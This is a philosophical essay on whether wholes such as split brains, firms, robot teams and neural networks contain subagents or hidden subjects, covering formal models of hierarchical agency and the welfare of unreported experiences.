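The strongest behavioural evidence so far comes from a teenager known as P.S., whose right hemisphere couldn't speak but could spell. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (*A Divided Mind*, 1977) asked him questions aloud with the important word missing, and flashed that word to his right hemisphere. He couldn't say what the word was, but he arranged Scrabble letters into an answer, mostly with his left hand. Asked who he was, he spelled "Paul". Asked about his mood, he spelled "good", but when the question later went to his left hemisphere, he answered "silly". Asked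 what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile race", although he usually said aloud that he would be a draftsman.

He also rated words, many of them names of people and things in his life. On the first day, the right hemisphere's ratings were consistently more negative than the left's. About a month later, in a test with a slightly different scale, the two hemispheres agreed exactly on 12 of 16 words. LeDoux and colleagues say that he was difficult to manage on the day of the first test and calm on the day of the second. Two days are too few to establish that the disagreement was connected to his behavior, but if it was, it influenced the boy as a whole even though he couldn't report it.

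P.S. had damage to his left hemisphere in early childhood, and his right hemisphere had unusual command of language, so his case shows what is possible but not what is typical. It is valuable because the answers came through a channel the speaking hemisphere didn't control and differed from what P.S. said aloud. They were also open-ended, whereas the reports of Hilgard's hidden observer followed whatever the experimenter had suggested.

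De Haan and colleagues propose a test that would establish the first of these features more firmly. A patient would repeatedly choose one of four options and indicate each choice by imagining a particular activity, which a scanner would read from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres chose independently and at random, they would agree about a quarter of the time, and their chance of agreeing ten times in a row would be (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. The options would need to be arbitrary, because two hemispheres with the same past may share preferences. Consistent disagreement would be strong evidence of two decision-makers. But two simple machines that pick numbers at random would disagree too, so the test couldn't show by itself that either decision-maker feels anything.

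A part would give better evidence of feeling if it responded to its own states in ways that nobody had trained or prompted. For example, its reports of discomfort should change when a drug reaches only that part, and it should give up something it wants in order to get the drug. Language alone would be weaker evidence, especially from a subagent built from a language model. An octopus arm has no language, but Crook's experiment suggests looking for an attached arm that learns to seek out an anaesthetic for an injury the central brain has no information about.

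## How formal models treat agents made of agents

Anyone who tests a divided brain has to make assumptions about which parts might be agents and which signals pass between them. A formal model makes such assumptions explicit. The modeller has to define the whole's percepts, memories and beliefs, and specify how they depend on those of the parts.

Jan Kulveit, who picks out composite agents by asking where Dennett's intentional stance is useful, thinks that no existing formalism does this well. He compares the situation to the time before game theory, when people who fought wars or played cards understood a good deal about conflict but had no general mathematics for it. He wants a theory of what he calls hierarchical agency to provide at least four things:

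- *The same type at every level.* If employees are agents in the theory, their company must be the same kind of mathematical object. A theory in which the workers are agents but the company is a "contract" would fail.
- *Different beliefs at different levels.* A company's view of its market may differ from its employees' views.
- *Goals about other levels.* A company may want its employees to be more loyal.
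- *Relations such as kindness.* The theory should be able to express whether a whole is kind to its parts, and whether its values develop out of theirs in a way we would consider fair.

Kulveit sees some promise in active inference, because it describes everything about an agent in terms of beliefs.

### When percepts become internal states

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that comes mainly from the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to his free energy principle, we can describe any system that keeps its structure over time as if it were minimising the surprise of its sensory states. Surprise here is a measure of how uncharacteristic a sensory state is for that kind of system, not a feeling (Ramstead, Kirchhoff and colleagues, *Multiscale integration*, 2019). For example, being out of water is very surprising for a fish. A system can't calculate surprise directly,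 so it minimises a quantity called variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise.

De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, sets out the theory for engineers. He divides the world into external states *x*, such as the position of a ball, an agent's sensory states *y*, its control states *u*, and its internal states *s*. The sensory and control states form the agent's Markov blanket, which means that

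*x* ⊥ *s* | (*y*, *u*).

Once someone knows *y* and *u*, they can learn nothing more about *s* from *x*, or about *x* from *s*. The internal states then encode a belief about the external ones, such as a best guess about where the ball is and how uncertain that guess is. De Vries notes that this is an interpretation, because the equations for how the states change don't require reading the internal states as beliefs.

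His example of a composite agent is a team of three robots that play football. Suppose that player 1 intends to pass to player 2 and broadcasts a signal. Player 2 receives it, updates its beliefs and gets ready for the ball. To model the team as one agent, de Vries separates the states that face the outside world from those that connect the players, and regroups them:

| States of the team | What they consist of |
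|---|---|
| External | the ball, the opponents and the pitch |
| Sensory | what the players' sensors register of the world outside the team |
| Control | the players' running and kicking |
| Internal | each player's internal states, the signals they send and receive, and shared states such as passing lanes |

The same signal is a percept for player 2 but an internal state for the team, because the modeller draws the agent's boundary in a different place in each case. The team doesn't perceive the signal, just as you don't perceive a message from one of your neurons to another.

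The regrouping also changes what the beliefs are about. Player 2 has beliefs about its teammates because they are outside it, but the team has beliefs only about what is outside the team, which is the ball and the opponents. The team contains information about where player 2 is standing, but in this model it has no belief about that. A whole modelled in this way has no beliefs or goals about its own parts unless the modeller adds something, so active inference meets Kulveit's first two requirements better than his third.

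The boundary depends on who else can receive the signal. If an opponent can pick up player 1's signal, it directly affects the world outside the team, so the modeller has to count it as one of the team's actions as well as one of player 2's percepts.

The regrouping produces a single agent only under three conditions. The players must influence each other through signals and shared surroundings, with no direct link between their internal states. Processes inside each player must be faster than interactions between players. And the team must settle into a stable pattern, so that some states are characteristic of the team and others are not.

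Suppose that player 2 hesitates for a twentieth of a second. The hesitation is among the team's internal states when the modeller first regroups them. But under the condition about speed, events inside the players are fast enough for the modeller to replace them with averages, so the final equations for the team may have no term for the hesitation. An observer who used only those equations could not then tell that it had happened.

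De Vries calls the football example schematic. He hasn't derived the three conditions for real robots, and he says the engineering case for active inference remains largely unvalidated.

### What a statistical boundary shows

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" for networks of variables. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) repeats the strict definition, in which the blanket of some variables is the smallest set of others that, once known, makes all the rest irrelevant to them. Suppose humid air makes a floor damp, the damp floor makes a packer slip, and nothing else affects whether she slips. Once we know how damp the floor is, also knowing the humidity doesn't help us predict the slip, so the floor's dampness is the slip's Markov blanket. Having a Markov blanket therefore doesn't make something an agent, and the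 blanket need not be a physical boundary.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, call blankets of this kind Pearl blankets. These are tools in a scientist's model. Work on the free energy principle often treats blankets as boundaries that exist in the world, such as cell membranes, which Bruineberg and colleagues call Friston blankets. They argue that the literature confuses the two. Pearl blankets have good empirical support but little philosophical significance, while Friston blankets could settle where a mind ends, but only with strong theoretical assumptions.

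This objection should be taken seriously partly because the mathematics applies so widely. *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024) uses the same condition, a Markov blanket, to mark the boundary of a microscopic particle, a planet and a human being. If a planet has a Markov blanket, having one isn't enough to make something an agent.

Defenders of the free energy principle have several replies. *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same construct in different mathematical settings, one static and the other changing over time. It also argues that scientists can use the principle as a tool without claiming to have found real boundaries. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes two stronger positions. A literalist holds that blankets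 are boundaries in the world, while a realist holds only that they usefully approximate such boundaries.

Ramstead and colleagues accept that a system has many nested boundaries and think the relevant one depends on what a researcher wants to explain. This fits the football team well, since someone predicting how the team will respond to a new opponent can use the team's boundary, while someone looking for a faulty radio needs the players' boundaries. But then "the team doesn't perceive the signal" follows from a choice of boundary, so it isn't a discovery about what the team is missing.

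A Markov blanket doesn't establish that a system feels anything, either. *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (Friston, Wiese and Hobson, 2020) calls any system with sensory states sentient, but means only that it responds to sensory impressions, not that it has phenomenal experience.

### Reference frames and borrowed memories

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021), in *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, try to say what a system can experience, starting from quantum information theory. When two physical systems aren't entangled, each has a state of its own, and whatever passes between them amounts to a finite string of answers to yes-or-no questions. We can picture this string as written on the boundary between them. The boundary is a Markov blanket, and the string is all that either system ever gets from the other.

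A string of answers has meaning only relative to a standard of comparison, which Fields and colleagues call a reference frame. A reference frame is a value from which a system can detect deviations, and some part of the system's physical structure has to embody it. In the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, the reference frame is a fixed ratio between two forms of a protein, at which the bacterium switches between swimming straight and tumbling.

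On this theory, a system can be aware only of things for which it has a reference frame. *E. coli* moves through three-dimensional space, but its only known spatial frame is the line from one end of its body to the other. Fields and colleagues infer that it doesn't experience three dimensions. They also describe *Myxococcus xanthus*, a bacterium that hunts in swarms, kills other microbes and eats the remains. It seems to detect prey and food with separate systems that don't communicate, so the swarm has no way to connect the killing with the food.

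A firm could be in a similar position with pain. It may reliably tell whether someone ticked "headache" on a form, but that only gives it a frame for ticks. If the theory is right, the firm would need a frame for pain that belonged to its own structure to be aware of pain, and the packer's frame wouldn't be enough.

A system can retrieve something only if it has made an irreversible record of it, and in this theory the only irreversible events are exchanges across a boundary. Retrievable memories must therefore lie on boundaries. To have private memories, a system must have a boundary inside it, which divides it into compartments. Each compartment is then part of the other's environment, and one can read what the other has written.

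Fields and colleagues argue that when a system retrieves a memory, it can't discover what recorded the memory, what event led to the recording, or what the circumstances were. They predict that a divided system will treat the memories it finds as records of its own past, whether or not they are. In support, they cite experiments in which researchers transplanted memories between animals or induced false memories in animals or people.

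Records sometimes carry labels. A memo may have Ana's signature on it, and the software that runs Anthropic's subagents stores each one's transcript in a separate file. A whole that keeps good records can therefore have strong evidence about which of its parts a memory came from. A defender of the theory could answer that a label is one more mark on the boundary and may be wrong. That is true, but it supports only the weaker prediction that a system can't be certain where a memory came from.

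The theory also bears on whether experiences can combine. Two frames in the same system can combine if the order in which the system applies them makes no difference. For example, someone who sees a red box combines a frame for boxes with a detector for colour. But Fields and colleagues say that combining the frames of different systems is "strictly undefined", because each system measures a different environment. Ana's environment includes Ben, Ben's includes Ana, and the pair's includes neither of them. The pair may have frames of its own, but a modeller would have to find them in the pair's physical structure and couldn't obtain them by combining Ana's with Ben's.

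This doesn't rule out inheritance. If a combination is undefined, the theory has no operation for it, but that doesn't prove it never happens. Fields and colleagues also don't explain why a system with the right frames should feel anything, a question they regard as a set of intuitions to overcome. Their conclusions about access need fewer assumptions. A system that can't distinguish two states can't use the difference between them, whether or not quantum theory is the right explanation.

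### Cells that share a signal

The biologist Michael Levin, one of the three, has used a related idea to explain how cells come to act as a single body. When a hormone attaches to a receptor on a cell's surface, the cell can respond to it as something from outside. But many neighbouring cells also have gap junctions, tiny channels that lead directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next. An ion that arrives this way is just like the ions already there, so the cell has no record that it came from elsewhere. If a wound sets off a signal in one cell, its neighbour may change as though the wound were its own. Levin suggests that being unable to tell their own signals from their neighbours' helps cells pursue shared goals, such as regrowing an organ.

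Communication between cells through gap junctions affects what the whole organism does, including the shape its body takes. Fields and colleagues describe experiments on the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, which can regrow missing parts of its body. When researchers block its gap junctions during regeneration, it can grow a head with a complete, working brain where its tail should be. The experiments don't show that a cell has memories beyond lasting traces of past events, and they give no evidence that a cell feels anything.

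If a planner receives no information about a slip, that information has stayed in the legs. In Levin's tissue, the information spreads, so the tissue as a whole can respond to the wound, but the shared signal doesn't identify the cell that was hurt. Similarly, a firm that collects only anonymous complaints can learn that somebody has a headache and buy better lamps, but it can't learn from the complaints that the packer has one.

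### The experiences of a joint agent

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and the mathematician Chetan Prakash include experience in their model from the start. In *Objects of consciousness* (Hoffman and Prakash, 2014), they define a *conscious agent* as a mathematical object with six parts. It has a set of possible experiences, a set of possible actions, and three rules. The rules give the probabilities for how the world leads to an experience, how an experience leads to a choice of action, and how an action changes the world. The last part is a whole number that counts the agent's steps.

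Hoffman and Prakash prove that when two conscious agents join, the result also fits the definition of a conscious agent. The original agents influence each other but "retain their identities". The new agent can have properties that neither of them had, such as a tendency to settle into a repeating cycle. The theory therefore offers a solution to the subject combination problem and conflicts with any strict anti-nesting principle.

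Are private experiences compatible with a joint agent of this kind? Consider the simplest way to build its set of experiences. Ana either tastes coffee or doesn't, and Ben either hears the radio or doesn't, so the pair has four possible experiences. When Ana tastes coffee while Ben hears the radio, the pair's experience is (coffee, radio). In this expression, "coffee" could stand for any of three things:

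- *Ana's own experience.* The pair then has the very taste that Ana has. This violates strong privacy, but not Roelofs's weak version, since Ana is part of the pair.
- *Another experience like Ana's.* This is compatible with even the strongest privacy, but the pair doesn't have Ana's experience.
- *A coordinate.* It helps to specify what the pair experiences, as latitude helps to specify a place, but the pair's experience may feel nothing like coffee.

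The mathematics is the same in each case. A joint agent is therefore compatible with private experiences, but the theorem doesn't show whether the joint agent also has its members' experiences.

In *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, Kleiner (2019) gives a reason why this is hard to settle. He calls an aspect of experience non-collatable if no reasonable method can establish whether two subjects both have it. Private and inexpressible aspects are non-collatable. A modeller can still label them, but each label is relative to one subject, so "coffee" in Ana's list of experiences and "coffee" in the pair's may name different things.

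Relations between experiences are easier to compare. If Ana and the pair could both report that coffee is more like cocoa than like lemonade, a researcher could check whether their experiences have the same structure. A match would be useful evidence, but two sets of experiences could have the same structure and still feel different.

The pair's access to its experiences is a further question. Suppose that Ana and Ben each continue to choose actions on the basis of their own experience alone. If Ana's experience is *x*₁ and Ben's is *x*₂, the probability that she does *a* while he does *b* is

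*P*(*a*|*x*₁) × *P*(*b*|*x*₂).

Neither factor depends on both experiences. Ana can't, for example, put down her cup exactly when Ben's radio comes on. The pair has (coffee, radio) on its list of experiences, but neither Ana nor Ben can act on that combination until one of them perceives something the other does. So even if the pair is a subject that has both experiences, it may be unable to use them together.

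The theorem also leaves open whether there is a joint subject at all. A thermostat has a few states, a few actions and rules that connect them to a room's temperature, so someone could describe it in much the same form. *Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* quotes Hoffman acknowledging that his definition is "just math" and can't create consciousness, and proposes different names for an actual agent and a model of one. Hoffman and Prakash have shown that two models can be combined into a third. This would show that two subjects can form a third only if everything that fits the definition were a subject.

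### What a pooled belief conceals

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, leave experience out. They represent an agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes. Borrowing from active inference, they let these probabilities stand both for what the agent predicts and for what it favours. A composite agent is then an agent of the same type, as Kulveit requires, and its probabilities come from those of its parts by *logarithmic pooling*:

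*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^βₙ.

Here *P*₁(*o*) is the probability that part 1 assigns to outcome *o*, and β₁ is that part's weight. The weights sum to 1, and dividing by *Z* makes the resulting probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose that an agent has two parts with equal weights. One gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.5. Raising a number to the power of one half is the same as taking its square root, so the whole's probability of rain is

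√(0.9 × 0.5) / [√(0.9 × 0.5) + √(0.1 × 0.5)] = 0.75.

The calculation is easier with odds. The parts' odds are 9:1 and 1:1, and the whole's odds are their geometric mean, 3:1, which is a probability of 0.75. The whole's belief would also have been 0.75 if both parts had given rain a probability of 0.75, or if their odds had been 27:1 and 1:3, which are probabilities of about 0.96 and 0.25.

An observer who knew only the whole's belief couldn't tell whether its parts agreed. Neither could the whole, if it had only the pooled belief to reason with. But if the part listed first in each pair stopped contributing, the whole's belief in rain would become 0.5, 0.75 or 0.25, depending on the pair.

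Adding more outcomes doesn't solve the problem. Specifying an agent's probabilities for *k* outcomes takes *k* − 1 numbers, because the last probability follows from the rest. With four outcomes, it therefore takes nine numbers to specify the beliefs of three parts, but only three to specify the beliefs of the whole. Even someone who knows the weights can't work out the parts' beliefs from those three numbers.

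Lee and colleagues prove a stronger result. An agent that gives every outcome some probability can be factored into any number of subagents, all with different beliefs from each other and from the whole, provided only that at least two of them have some weight. In the rain example, four equally weighted subagents with odds of 6:1, 1.5:1, 30:1 and 0.3:1 also produce a 0.75 probability of rain.

Being able to decompose an agent in this way is therefore no evidence that it has such parts. This matters especially for neural networks, because the formula fits many of them easily. They compute their final probabilities from scores, and adding scores from several sources amounts to logarithmic pooling. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the components in their theory needn't correspond to any circuit or persona that researchers could identify in a trained model.

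The whole's belief also doesn't determine how many parts it has. If a modeller replaces one part with a group of subagents whose pooled belief and total weight match that part's, the whole's belief stays the same. The parts' weights can also change while the whole hardly does. Suppose a developer gives more weight to a helpful persona in a language model but keeps the model's overall behaviour close to what it was. If the increase is large enough compared with the change the developer allows, it has to be offset, either by other components similar to the helpful persona losing weight or by an opposed component gaining it.

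Lee and colleagues also examine whether the parts benefit from joining, which comes closest to Kulveit's requirement about kindness. They score a part by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what happens. A part benefits if its score is higher when outcomes follow the whole's probabilities than when they follow its own. When there are only two outcomes and two parts with different beliefs, one part can't benefit without the other doing worse. In the rain example, the part that gives 0.9 does worse, and the score of the part that gives 0.5 stays the same.

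With three outcomes, every part can gain from joining. Suppose one part gives three outcomes probabilities of 8, 2 and 90 per cent, and the other gives them 2, 8 and 90 per cent. With equal weights, the pooled probabilities are about 4.1, 4.1 and 91.8 per cent. Each part's score, using natural logarithms, rises from about −0.375 to −0.360. The parts disagree about the unlikely outcomes, and joining makes the outcome they both favour more likely.

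However, a part's gain needn't extend to its own parts. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can score better after joining a larger one while one of its subagents scores worse. So even in this very simple model, an improvement at one level is weak evidence of an improvement at the level below. (The scores concern beliefs and preferences, and don't measure how anything feels.)

### Does a mind have agents as parts?

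Kulveit expects that it will be reasonable to model the first artificial general intelligence as a composite, much as one can model a single human mind. A commenter replied that multi-agent models fit the human mind poorly, and that the idea has been around since the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. AI systems may have components with different abilities and tendencies, but on this view calling those components agents would not be very useful.

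The factoring theorem partly supports the critic. Since anyone can rewrite a single agent as a committee, someone who describes a mind as one needs to show that this description predicts something the simpler one doesn't. Split-brain research offers a few candidates, such as P.S.'s right hemisphere spelling out a different ambition from the one he spoke aloud. Examples in ordinary minds are much harder to find. The objection doesn't apply to firms, since an observer can meet the employees one by one.

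Another commenter suggested testing for agency at each level separately. A decision would show intent only if some combination of beliefs and desires made it uniquely the best one. Suppose that two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. Tossing would be uniquely best for a player who believed that her opponent would anticipate a choice of heads or tails and beat her, but couldn't anticipate a toss, so each player can have intent.

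The pair can also count as one agent whose possible outcomes are the four combinations of heads and tails. If both players toss, each combination has a probability of one quarter, so the value of tossing is the average value of the four. That average can't be higher than the value of the best combination, which the pair could have chosen directly. No beliefs or desires could therefore make a double toss uniquely the best decision, so the pair has no intent, although both players do. If both players choose heads instead, the pair can have intent too. The commenter calls this model extremely simplistic, but it can be used to determine whether there is intent at each level.

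### What to specify at each level

Together, these models show which features have to be specified separately when modelling a whole and its parts. If two cases share one feature but differ in another, the first feature doesn't determine the second.

| What to specify | Why it needs its own specification |
|---|---|
| Percepts and actions at each level | The same signal is a percept for player 2 and an internal state for the team. |
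| How the parts' beliefs produce the whole's | Beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 pool to 0.75 with equal weights, but to 0.63 if the part that gives 0.9 has only a quarter of the weight. |
| What the parts believe | A whole with a belief of 0.75 can have parts that agree, parts that disagree sharply, or hundreds of parts. |
| What each level retains, and whether records show their source | Averaging can remove a player's hesitation from the model of the team, and a shared signal can outlast any evidence of which cell sent it. |
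| What each level can use, and for what | The pair can have (coffee, radio) on its list of experiences while neither member can act on the combination. |
| What each level represents about the others | Player 2 has beliefs about its teammates, but the team modelled as one agent doesn't. |
| Which levels have experiences, and how those experiences are related | "Coffee" can stand for Ana's own experience, a similar one or only a coordinate, without any change in the mathematics. |

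Some of these choices constrain others. Once a modeller has fixed the parts' beliefs and the rule for pooling them, the whole's belief follows. If the team's percepts come only from its players' sensors, the team can't perceive a ball that no sensor detects.

Suppose a modeller wants the football team to know when one of its players has a damaged knee. If only the player registers the damage, the team doesn't yet know about it, because the damage is just one more of the team's internal states. The modeller could add a robot coach that receives reports from the players and decides who plays. This would give the team an internal boundary of the kind Fields and colleagues describe, with the players on one side and the coach on the other. The coach would be a top controller, so the knowledge would belong to one part of the team but would guide what the team does.

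The coach could be wrong if the player's report is wrong, and may rest the wrong player if the reports are anonymous. The modeller can work all this out from the first six rows of the table and predict every substitution the team will make. None of those predictions depends on the last row, so watching the substitutions can't show whether the damaged knee hurts the player, the team, both or neither.

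## What unreported experiences would mean for welfare

Whether a player's damaged knee hurts matters to someone deciding whether to repair it for the player's own sake, even if it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict the team's substitutions. The decision about repair concerns welfare, which is how well or badly things go for a subject. On one common view, hedonism, welfare depends only on experiences that feel good or bad, which philosophers call valenced experiences. Other views also count whether a subject's preferences are satisfied. On either view, a composite agent could contain a good deal of welfare that it never reports.

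### What "I feel fine" is evidence of

We usually find out how someone feels by asking. A composite's answer comes from the parts that produce its reports, so it is evidence about a hidden part's welfare only if that welfare tends to rise and fall with what the composite reports. Reports can also mislead. If a firm had a record year because its packers skipped their breaks, a positive annual report is a sign that the packers are doing badly.

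Fischer and colleagues doubt that a brain's hidden subsystems, if they are conscious at all, feel good and bad when the person does. The subsystems' feelings might have no effect on what the person does, in which case natural selection could not have matched them to the person's feelings. But some neurons may help produce the unpleasant feelings that people report and not the pleasant ones. A subsystem containing many of these neurons might be more likely to feel bad when the person does, though it is unclear how strong this tendency would be.

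If there is no such tendency, a drug that relieves a person's pain is as likely to make her hidden parts worse off as better off. Someone who wants to maximise expected welfare could then leave the parts out of the decision, even if there are many of them.

### When a whole does well and its parts don't

Brian Tomasik coined the term "suffering subroutines" in 2011. In programming, a subroutine is a piece of code that does one task for a larger program. On his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik extends the word to the parts of almost any system, and he is most interested in parts too simple to report any suffering. He argues that their welfare can differ from the welfare of the whole. For example, a China brain could be content while the citizens who make it up are miserable.

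His other examples involve ordinary people. Suppose, for illustration, that alcohol makes the nervous system in the gut suffer. A drinker could then enjoy a glass of wine that hurt part of her. Or suppose someone sees a garden hose that looks like a snake. On global workspace theory, one coalition of processes in her brain may promote fear while another promotes seeing the hose as harmless. If the second wins, she walks on calmly, but the first coalition may have had a preference that went unsatisfied.

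Tomasik also imagines a future in which computers simulate people who live in constant bliss. Their minds might still contain signals that lose the competition for control, and the computers' operating systems would still shut down processes before they had finished. If these events count as suffering, none of the simulated people would notice it except through philosophical reflection. This future might even contain more suffering than galaxies full of simple factories, because a humanlike mind has more sophisticated parts.

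These examples show that welfare *could* diverge in this way, but not that a gut or a losing coalition has any welfare. The firm is a stronger example because its packers clearly have welfare, and it can achieve all its aims while they are unhappy.

### Tomasik's doubts

Tomasik is unsure how much simple parts matter, and he raises several difficulties for anyone who tries to take them into account.

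It is hard to tell what a simple part wants. In some neural networks, several output units score the possible actions, and the network takes the one with the highest score. The scores don't show whether the losing units wanted to win or only to report accurately how good their options looked. An application form doesn't show how much a person wants a job either, but sending the selection committee a gift would be a clue. Similarly, a unit that sabotaged its rivals would more clearly want to win. But an observer who treats the saboteur and its rivals as one system might say that the system wanted the sabotage.

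It is also unclear whether a part is doing well or badly. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, might be happy because it nearly always succeeds, or unhappy because it spends almost all its running time without having found the route. In reinforcement learning, the sign of a reward isn't a reliable guide to whether the agent feels pleasure or pain. Subtracting 6 from every reward turns rewards of 5 and 1 into −1 and −5, but the agent will still prefer the first and behave exactly as before, as long as its actions don't affect how long the task lasts.

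Counting parts, or their preferences, is no easier. When a compiler copies a subroutine's instructions into the main program to save time, the same computation takes place, but there is no longer a separate piece of code to count. And if anything with inputs and outputs counts as a subroutine, then so does all of your body except your nose. The number of frustrated preferences depends on which preferences we attribute to the parts. Suppose twenty processes write to the same region of a disk, each replacing what the last one wrote. Nineteen are frustrated if each wanted its own data to stay there, but none are if each wanted only that there be some data there.

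Tomasik suggests dealing with some of this uncertainty by adding up interpretations. If *P* is a physical process and *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on are the concepts that might apply to it, then

value(*P*) = Σ value(*C*ᵢ) × plausibility(*P*, *C*ᵢ).

Suppose that seriously frustrating someone's goals has a value of −100. A video game character barely has goals, so the plausibility of describing its defeat as frustration might be 0.0001. Multiplying the two gives the defeat a value of −0.01. One such defeat matters little, but ten thousand would matter as much as seriously frustrating one person's goals. Tomasik worries that this reasoning may lead to absurd results, since two electrons that repel each other could be said to prefer being further apart, and electrons vastly outnumber subroutines.

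Counting is even harder when minds are nested. In *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), also by Tomasik, one speaker compares a chief executive to the conscious centre of a company and suggests that the company's divisions, its workers and the coalitions in each worker's brain might all be conscious too. The other speaker asks whether the lowest level would then outweigh all the others, a question the first mostly leaves to future generations.

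### Subjects who didn't choose

Hidden subjects would also raise questions about responsibility. In *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, Crummett (2022) introduces the idea of a *non-agential subject*, which exists within an organism and has conscious experiences that matter morally, but is not morally responsible for some or all of the organism's voluntary actions. Crummett argues that typical adult humans may well contain such subjects. He says this would have important and surprising implications for various ethical issues, so ethicists should pay more attention to whether such subjects exist.

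The lack of responsibility would matter because we usually think people may harm themselves in ways they may not harm others. A runner who chooses to finish a marathon on a sprained ankle seems to wrong nobody. But if her body contains another subject who feels the pain and had no say, she is hurting someone who didn't agree to it. Similarly, even if a prisoner deserves his punishment, other subjects inside him may not.

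Consent raises the same problem. Tomasik quotes a woman who agreed to a painful cervical screening because she judged it worth a few minutes of pain. She wrote that another part of her was not convinced by the maths and was "probably not capable of math". She may just have been describing mixed feelings vividly. But if the reluctant part were a subject, it would not be obvious that it had agreed too.

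We can't work out from any of this how to treat such a subject. A hidden subject in the prisoner might not mind prison, or might suffer more from something the prisoner enjoys. Until we can find out what is good or bad for it, we may have reason to care about it without knowing what to do.

### From 17 subjects to 68,801

People often weigh an uncertain possibility by multiplying its probability by how much would be at stake. Fischer and colleagues apply this method to the two premises of the argument for conscious subsystems, which are that some parts of a brain would be conscious in isolation and that these parts stay conscious inside a larger conscious system.

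A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's about 220 million. If there is one conscious subsystem for every 220 million neurons, a human brain contains about 400. Suppose that someone gives the first premise a probability of 0.2, and the second a probability of 0.2 if the first is true. The probability that both are true is 0.04. If either is false, the calculation assumes that the brain contains one subject. The expected number is therefore

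0.2 × 0.2 × 400 + (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) × 1 = 16 + 0.96 = 16.96.

Someone who is 96 per cent confident that a human head contains just one subject should still expect about 17 subjects on average.

Much smaller subsystems give a much larger number. A human brain could be divided into 8.6 million groups of 10,000 neurons, each the size of a small insect's brain. Suppose that, if both premises are true, there is also a probability of 0.2 that all these groups are conscious. Then the expected number is

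0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 8,600,000 + (1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) × 1 ≈ 68,801.

The probability that there is only one subject has risen from 96 to 99.2 per cent, but the expected number of subjects is about 4,000 times larger. Nearly all of that number comes from the remaining 0.8 per cent, and it is very sensitive to probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate. Reducing each of them from 0.2 to 0.05 lowers the expected number to about 1,076.

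The same method has a much smaller effect when a hypothesis proposes only a few extra subjects. With Gottlieb's probabilities, the expected number of subjects is no more than 1.1 for a split-brain patient, if there are at most two, and 1.2 for an octopus in normal conditions.

### Why not act on the numbers?

The hypothesis that brains contain conscious subsystems has drawn attention partly because it seems to favour helping humans over animals. If a human brain contains hundreds of times as many subjects as a chicken's, relieving a human's pain might matter hundreds of times more. Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on the hypothesis, partly for reasons that apply even if it is true.

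If human brains have conscious subsystems, chicken brains probably do too. The calculation that gave 68,801 subjects for a human gives about 177 for a chicken, a ratio of about 389 to 1. Fischer and colleagues compare this ratio with estimates that, if the welfare of chickens and humans counts equally, campaigns to improve conditions for farmed chickens are between 5,000 and 45,000 times as cost-effective as the best global health charities. They haven't checked these estimates, but even a tenth of the lowest would be 500, which is more than 389, so counting conscious subsystems wouldn't reverse the comparison.

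The theories of consciousness that make hidden subsystems more likely also make consciousness in very small animals more likely. An average human body carries an estimated 1.5 to 2.5 million mites, which together have about 1 per cent as many neurons as a human brain. There are about 20 quadrillion ants on Earth. Someone who takes hidden subsystems seriously may therefore have to spend far more on studying invertebrate welfare.

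Supposing that subsystems have very faint feelings avoids these conclusions only if the person's own feelings outweigh those of 8.6 million subsystems. Each subsystem's feelings would then have to be millions of times less intense than the person's, and Fischer and colleagues know of no theory that supports such a large difference.

Their more general reason is that the probabilities are low, a new argument could easily change them, and no available experiment could settle the matter. Equally speculative theories may also have the opposite implication. For example, small brains might have the most intense feelings because they have fewer mental resources for coping with them. Someone who redirected money after each new argument might keep reversing course and never build anything that lasts. Fischer and colleagues suggest looking for ways to test such hypotheses and, in the meantime, treating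 different types of brain roughly equally, or at least limiting the resources allocated on the basis of conscious subsystems.

This is advice about how to act under uncertainty, so it doesn't show that hidden subjects wouldn't matter. In *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) similarly conclude that panpsychism probably greatly expands the range of things that matter morally, but probably has little practical significance.

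### Does a shared pain count twice?

The expected numbers apply only if the subsystems don't overlap. If they can, there could be vastly more of them. You would still be conscious without any one of your neurons, so perhaps your brain minus that neuron is a conscious subject now. There are 86 billion ways to leave out one neuron, and far more ways to leave out two. These subjects would presumably share almost all their experiences. If inheritance is true, a whole and its part share experiences too.

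Luke Roelofs and the philosopher Jeff Sebo ask how to count welfare in such cases. We could count by subject, so that a pain shared by two subjects is twice as bad as the same pain in one, or by state, so that a shared pain counts once however many subjects have it.

Our intuitions conflict about whether a pain matters more when more subjects feel it. If you and a friend share the sensations of one hand and someone hits it with a hammer, two people are in severe pain, and it seems unfair to give you both only as much weight as one. But if each person is a cloud of overlapping subjects, and a larger person's cloud contains many more of them, then hitting the larger person's hand hurts many more subjects, though it doesn't seem any worse.

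Roelofs and Sebo propose counting states, but add that how good or bad an experience is depends largely on the rest of the mind it belongs to. The taste of ketchup that the Hogan twins may share seems pleasant to Krista and unpleasant to Tatiana, so its value can't lie in the taste alone. Likewise, the blow to the hand may frighten you and ruin your friend's evening plans, and the two of you don't share those effects.

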